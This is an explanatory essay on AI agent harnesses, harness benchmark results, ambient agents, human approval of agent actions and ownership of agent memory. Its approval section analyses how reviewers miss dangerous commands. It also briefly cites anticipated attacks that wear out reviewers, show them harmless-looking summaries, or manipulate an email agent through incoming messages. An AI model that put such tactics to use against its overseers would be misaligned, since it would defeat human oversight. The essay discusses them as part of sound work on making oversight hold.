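The ready-made parts of a harness such as Deep Agents are most useful on long jobs. Suppose the shop asks an agent to check 400 claims for lost parcels against a courier's records. A planning tool lets the model write a to-do list and tick items off, so at claim 250 the list still shows what remains. A file system stores the courier's records and the agent's notes, and the model opens only the parts it needs. Compaction keeps the conversation within the context window. Subagents each check a batch of claims.

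This is still the plain loop underneath. In LangChain's version, developers can insert their own code at set points, such as before each model call or around each tool call. LangChain adds compaction the same way.

Chase predicted that generic planning would move into the models. Models did get better at planning, but builders still give them a planning tool for writing down their plans.

### The same model in different harnesses

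In January 2026, Chase said that Claude Code was not at the top of the rankings for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete through a command line. He took this as a sign that the labs don't necessarily build the best harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, has a table of public results for the same model in different harnesses. The table also includes results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and other issues from real software projects.

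| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's own) |

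For the twenty models with Terminal-Bench results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. A better model can make a larger difference. In Codex, the score rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5. These leaderboard results don't come from a controlled experiment. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that different teams built the public harnesses with different budgets, so the scores don't show which components matter.

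*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a more controlled test by LangChain. The company kept the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed and raised Deep Agents' score on Terminal-Bench from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the harness. The agent had often stopped after rereading its solution, so the team added a reminder to test the work before finishing. It also gave the agent a map of its directories, warnings about the time left, and a prompt to reconsider after many edits to the same file. With the maximum reasoning setting throughout, the agent scored only 53.9% because it ran out of time. The gain on other work is probably smaller, because LangChain tuned the harness on the same benchmark it reported and time warnings help most where time limits are strict.

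METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit from these more developed products. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

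The test may have put the products at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although no user was present. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with the simple loop and GPT-5 with Triframe. An elaborate generic routine may therefore have stopped helping one model while still helping another, which only partly fits Chase's 2024 forecast.

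Other comparisons confirm that the best harness depends on the model. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four harnesses on six benchmarks, using three models for the overall ranking. They scored each harness relative to the best one for the same model and benchmark, and gave no credit for runs that ended abnormally or without a usable result. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, came first with 87.5 out of 100, and Deep Agents came last with 64.2. But with a fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Deep Agents had the highest average of the four harnesses on Terminal-Bench.

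The overall result is awkward for LangChain because in February 2026 Chase had promoted Deep Agents as the only harness he knew of that wasn't tied to a particular model or application stack.

Harnesses seem to matter less for some kinds of work. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested three harnesses on investment-banking tasks and found that the choice had a modest effect on quality but a large effect on running time. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, neither Claude Code nor Codex was consistently better across four models.

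### Will models make harnesses unnecessary?

Chase (2026) argues in *Your harness, your memory* that models will not absorb the software around them, as some people expect. Developers no longer need much of the scaffolding they used in 2023, he says, but new kinds have replaced it. An agent is by definition a model interacting with tools and data, so there will always be a system, or harness, that connects them. He adds that even the web search built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's services is a small, hidden harness. He also cites the leaked source code of Claude Code, which came to 512,000 lines, and reasons that if the makers of the best model invest that much in a harness, harnesses will continue to be needed.

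The argument from definition is correct, but a very small program would meet the definition. O'Reilly's *Stop overengineering your agent harness* describes a working coding agent in 131 lines of Python.

The 512,000 lines show that Anthropic invests heavily in Claude Code, but not that the model needs them to do its work. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in production harnesses serves other purposes, such as safety, user experience and extensions. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for the apps and other interfaces through which people and programs use it. Mini-SWE-agent has a core of only about 100 lines, and with Opus 4.5 it came within about four points of Anthropic's own result on SWE-bench Verified.

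Permission checks, crash recovery and user interfaces will probably last, because companies need them however good the model is. The parts that make up for a model's weaknesses are less likely to last. Trivedy expects guardrails against blind retries and unchecked work to "almost surely dissolve over time". New scaffolding may replace them, as it has before, but three years is a short record to extrapolate from.

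The web search example also shows how Chase could be right while LangChain loses business. When OpenAI runs the search loop behind its own service, there is still a harness, but the developer no longer builds or chooses it. Chase urges developers to resist this, mainly because whoever controls the harness also controls the agent's memory.

### When to build one's own

Chase doesn't expect most companies to build their own harness, because building one is much harder than building a framework. In his 2026 talk for Sequoia Capital, he advised starting with an existing harness, such as Deep Agents, Codex or Claude Code, and customising it more the further the task is from what the model saw in training. As in his April 2025 forecast, training on the task matters, but it now affects how much to customise the loop more than whether to use one.

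An agent for an unusual task, such as legal work, may need a custom harness, but it still has to do familiar things like edit files. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models to edit files in different ways, so Chase recommends giving each model the editing tool it was trained to use. Deep Agents switches between tools for this reason.

Developers usually can't see a model's training data, so they have to test how well a harness suits their task. LangChain did this for Engine, its agent for finding faults in traces, by running Deep Agents, Codex and Claude Code on a benchmark built for that job. The team noticed that Codex did well by writing lots of small scripts, so they designed Engine to do the same. A test like this is a better guide than a public ranking, which may change with the next model. When an audience member asked whether harnesses would converge on one design, Chase said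 he didn't know.

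## Ambient agents, human approval and who owns an agent's memory

Codex and Claude Code usually start work when a person types a request, but Chase thinks many agents should start without one. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) complained that chat users have to open a window and write a message every time they want something done, and that the agent can do only one thing for them at a time. He defined ambient agents as agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", potentially on several events at once. An event might be an incoming email or a set time of day.

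In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a talk from 2025, he compared chatbots and ambient agents in more detail. An ambient agent is started by a background event rather than a user's message. People mostly use one chatbot at a time, perhaps with a few windows open, but as many ambient agents can run as there are events. Chatbot users get bored waiting, so a chatbot has time for only a tool call or two, while an agent in the background can plan, call many tools and check its own work. But because it runs without the user knowing, it needs a way to reach them other than an open chat window.

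The definition covers how an agent starts and how many can run, but not how much the model decides. The earlier program that sorts complaints from other email is ambient if it runs on every incoming message, although it is barely agentic. A coding agent that works all night on a typed request is highly agentic but not ambient. The lower limit is vague. Chase asks only that human messages not be the sole trigger, so a chatbot that also sends a weekly summary arguably qualifies.

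### The email assistant

Chase says that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous". His usual example is the assistant he built for his own email, which drafts replies and schedules meetings. It involves him in three ways, which he calls notify, question and review. If someone sends him a document to sign, the assistant notifies him, because it can't sign for him but he should know. If someone invites him to a conference and the assistant's instructions don't cover his preferences, it asks him a question. Before it sends a reply, he reviews the draft and can approve it, edit it or explain what to change.

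Review is the most dependable of these because a developer can require it in the code before any email goes out. The agent sends a question only if the model detects that it lacks information. If it guesses that Chase wants to attend the conference, he can find out only at the review stage.

The assistant first contacted him through Slack, where unanswered requests piled up and were easy to lose. LangChain then built the Agent Inbox, borrowing from email inboxes and customer-support ticketing. It lists every open request, and clicking on one shows the agent's proposed action.

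The agent can wait for an answer because LangGraph saves its state after each step. When it reaches a review, the program saves the draft and its place in the run, then stops. When Chase responds, perhaps a day later, it loads the saved state, adds his response and continues. LangGraph also keeps the earlier states, which allows what Chase calls "time travel". A user can return to step 10 of a 100-step run, change something and let the agent continue from there. Going back doesn't undo the agent's effects outside the program, such as an invitation it sent at step 40.

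Chase gives three reasons for keeping a person involved. It lowers the stakes, because developers can release an imperfect agent if someone checks its dangerous actions. It builds trust, because the agent asks questions and proposes ideas as a colleague would. And it gives the agent feedback to learn from. The second benefit can undermine the first, since people who trust an agent may check it less.

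### Do people read what they approve?

Chase wrote that if an agent needs the user's explicit approval to send an email, "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". That is true only if the user reads the drafts, which would be harder with the thousands of agents Chase also wants running in the background.

Suppose 1,000 agents each write one draft a day, and a person needs one minute to read a draft carefully. Reading them all would take nearly 17 hours. Someone with two hours a day for the job could read 120 drafts, leaving 880 unread. To get through all 1,000 in those two hours, they would have 7.2 seconds per draft. If 2% of the drafts contain a serious mistake, they would have 20 bad drafts to find.

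With the careful reader in the example, 120 emails go out each day whether there are 120 agents or 10,000. Chase had described this limit in 2024, when he told Sequoia Capital that a human constantly in the loop puts an "upper bound" on how much work a system can do. He preferred agents that work alone and sometimes check in, but he acknowledged that the more they do alone, the greater the risk that they go wrong.

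Most of the evidence on how people handle approval requests comes from coding agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

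That shift could be sensible. Later data from Anthropic gives more reason to doubt human approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little because most commands are harmless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the person with 1,000 drafts caught mistakes at the overall rate, about 17 of the 20 bad emails would go out.

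Approval may work better for email. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code wasn't at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. Drafts are also easier to judge than shell commands. The same users who approved nearly every command rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so people seem to push back when they have something substantial to read. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted or corrected the agent on about half of their prompts. Chase reading replies to people he knows is probably a fairly good check, but the same design probably isn't with 1,000 agents.

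Heavy supervision may even be associated with worse reviewing. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing their reviewers, and warns that this can happen long before any visible failure.

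One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If the 1,000 agents sent 5% of their drafts for review, one person could read all 50 in under an hour, but this works only if the 20 bad drafts are among them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Willison agreed that this is better than constant confirmation, but pointed out that the other 11% still get through.

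An email agent also reads messages from strangers, some of whom may try to manipulate it. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Restricting what an agent can do is safer against such attacks than relying on human approval, because an assistant without access to a bank account can't send money even if a tired user approves it. Developers seem to want limits like these. In 59% of the survey responses about granting agents more autonomy, they asked for agents with set bounds, visible actions or actions they could reverse.

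Chase's own inbox also needed more of his attention than he had planned. In January 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that the first version would message him, take his response and then make him wait for the next message. He often wanted only a very small change to a draft and didn't want to leave and come back for it. LangChain changed the inbox so that opening it started a live chat, which he called "a big unlock". He had presented chat as a severe limitation a year earlier, but now used it for the part of the job where a person and an agent work on the same draft. He doubted that a purely asynchronous design works yet, though it might once agents need less correction.

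### Dots and Muse

Large companies now sell always-on agents to the public. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot uses a browser on a cloud computer and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins. In one OpenAI demonstration, a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery. The user picks one, and the Dot waits for approval before ordering.

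Dots meet Chase's first condition, because nobody had asked for dinner. They probably meet the second too, since they monitor ongoing work across several apps. The dinner order also follows his patterns, because the agent asks which meal to order and has the user review the order before the purchase. OpenAI limits background research to read-only tools. Users can set rules that block certain actions or require approval, and only they can change a password.

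On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after starting with those who pay $100. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company had described Dots as "compute-heavy" and now sends some tasks to cheaper models. Chase's picture of thousands of agents per person therefore depends on falling costs as well as human attention.

Meta released Muse three weeks before Dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas", which fits the first condition. It is less clear from that description how well Muse fits the second. Muse can read a user's email and calendar, according to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts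 in a month and a half, though some may use it only as a chatbot.

Muse also shops for people, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Quick approval would then carry a risk that it doesn't with Chase's email assistant, because Meta would earn money when the user approves a purchase.

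### From corrections to memory

Chase's third reason for keeping people involved is that an agent can't learn from its users if they never interact with it. For example, LangChain's Agent Builder, a tool for making agents without code, stores an agent's instructions in files. When a user says the agent should have done Y instead of X, the agent edits those files, and later runs use the new version. Chase also wanted to add a process that reads the day's traces every night and updates the instructions.

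Careless approval could spoil this feedback. The agent learns something about Chase's tone if he rewrites a stiff opening line, but if he approves the draft unread, a system that learns from approvals would record the stiff line as a success.

In April 2026, Chase argued that memory affects who should control the harness. Memory is a form of context, he reasoned, and the harness manages context, so a company that uses a closed harness gives control of its agent's memory to whoever runs that harness. Switching then becomes harder because the new agent starts without what the old one had learned.

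He took the middle step from Sarah Wooders of Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory. She argued that people can't simply plug memory into a harness, because the harness controls many things that an outside tool can't, such as how instruction files enter the context and what it keeps when it shortens a long conversation.

Chase distinguishes three degrees of lock-in. In the mildest, a model provider stores the conversation on its own servers, as OpenAI's Responses API does, so a developer can't resume the same thread with another company's model. A closed harness such as Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is worse. It may leave some files on the developer's machine, but nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how the harness uses them, so another harness can't take over. Chase considers the worst case to be a service, such as Claude Managed Agents, that keeps the entire harness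 and the long-term memory behind an API.

His evidence that memory matters is a story about his email assistant, which by then ran on Fleet, LangChain's no-code platform. Someone accidentally deleted the assistant after it had built up memory over several months. He made a new one from the same template but found the replacement much worse, and had to teach it his preferences and tone again. He had told Sequoia a similar story in January about trying to move an older email agent into Agent Builder. The prompt and tools were the same, but the memories didn't carry over, and he still hadn't fully switched.

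Both stories support the claim that memory is valuable, but neither involves a closed provider. The deletion happened on LangChain's own platform, and a backup would have solved it. In the migration, Chase had built the original agent and his company controlled the destination, yet the memories didn't carry over. Owning the software evidently doesn't make memory portable unless somebody builds a way to move it.

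The value of memory also depends on the agent's job. Chase said ChatGPT's memory hadn't made him more attached to the product, because he mostly asks it unrelated one-off questions. An email agent does the same work for the same person every day, so each correction stays useful.

### Could memory be separate?

Chase's argument is weakest where it moves from managing memory to owning it. A harness has to control when to load a note that Chase likes short replies, but the note can be an ordinary text file that he keeps. Another harness might load it at a different time and still write shorter emails.

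Hendrickson makes a similar distinction in *Your agent harness owns context, not truth*. He agrees with Wooders about what the model sees during a session, but thinks facts that should last for months belong in a separate store. He uses four harnesses, and improving the memory inside each would still leave their memories inconsistent. He is building such a store as a product, so he has his own commercial interest, but he also describes one from another company, Hindsight, that already works with Claude Code. The harness runs small scripts at fixed moments to save every conversation to an outside server and fetch relevant memories for each new prompt.

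Chase allows that separate memory systems may make sense once developers agree on good practice, but says that time hasn't come. Hindsight suggests that it partly has, even for a closed harness. The separation is still incomplete, because an outside store can't control what the harness drops from a conversation.

Exporting memory is harder when the provider produces it in the background. OpenAI uses a process called "dreaming" to build ChatGPT's memory from many past conversations. A user who copied only the list of saved memories would miss much of what the system had inferred. Paterson's *Agent memory as a file format* proposes a portable format, but the labs have little reason to adopt one if memory keeps customers from leaving.

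An open-source harness protects developers from lock-in less than Chase suggests. He says himself that OpenAI's Codex is open source but produces an encrypted summary of long conversations that is useless outside OpenAI's systems. A closed harness that kept its notes in plain text on the user's computer would be easier to leave. A developer worried about lock-in should probably ask where the memory is stored and whether another program can read it.

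### LangChain's own managed service

These questions apply to LangChain as well. In August 2026 it released Managed Deep Agents in public beta. Developers write an agent as a folder of files, and LangSmith, the company's commercial platform, runs it. The service stores the agents' memory. It also suits ambient agents well, because it can start them on a schedule or in response to events in other software, and pause them for approval.

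In *Why managed agents are the next big thing in agent building*, Chase (2026) argued that bundling the harness with its infrastructure saves developers from picking a harness and assembling the rest piece by piece. Four months after using Claude Managed Agents as his example of the worst lock-in, he praised it for making agents "super easy" to create.

Chase's own checklist is a fair way to judge LangChain's Managed Deep Agents. In *What does it mean to "own your intelligence"?*, published two weeks before the product's release, Chase (2026) asks whether a company could easily switch models, and with Managed Deep Agents it can. He also asks whether the company can control exactly what reaches the model at every step. It largely can, because the harness is open source and developers can add their own code.

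The product does worse at letting an agent run the same way on any cloud or on a local device. At launch it ran only in the US region of LangSmith's cloud. Moreira (2026), in *Managed Deep Agents is now in Public Beta*, directs users who want direct control over stored data to a different LangSmith product, and those who want to run the harness themselves to the open-source version. One customer he quotes likes the service for avoiding "model or lab lock-in". It does avoid that, but the customer depends on LangSmith instead.

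Another item on Chase's checklist is whether a company can take what its agent has learned to an entirely different system. The agent keeps its memories as files, which should make them easy to read and copy, but the files are stored in LangSmith's Context Hub. *Introducing Managed Deep Agents* (Moreira, 2026) explains that in the self-run version, the developer owns the memory store and the server. That version meets the standard Chase set in April, when he recommended Deep Agents partly because companies could use their own databases. The managed version meets it only in part, but is still more open than a service that hides both the harness and the memory. A company considering the managed version could copy the memory files into a self-run agent early on and compare the two agents' drafts, before it has months of corrections to lose.
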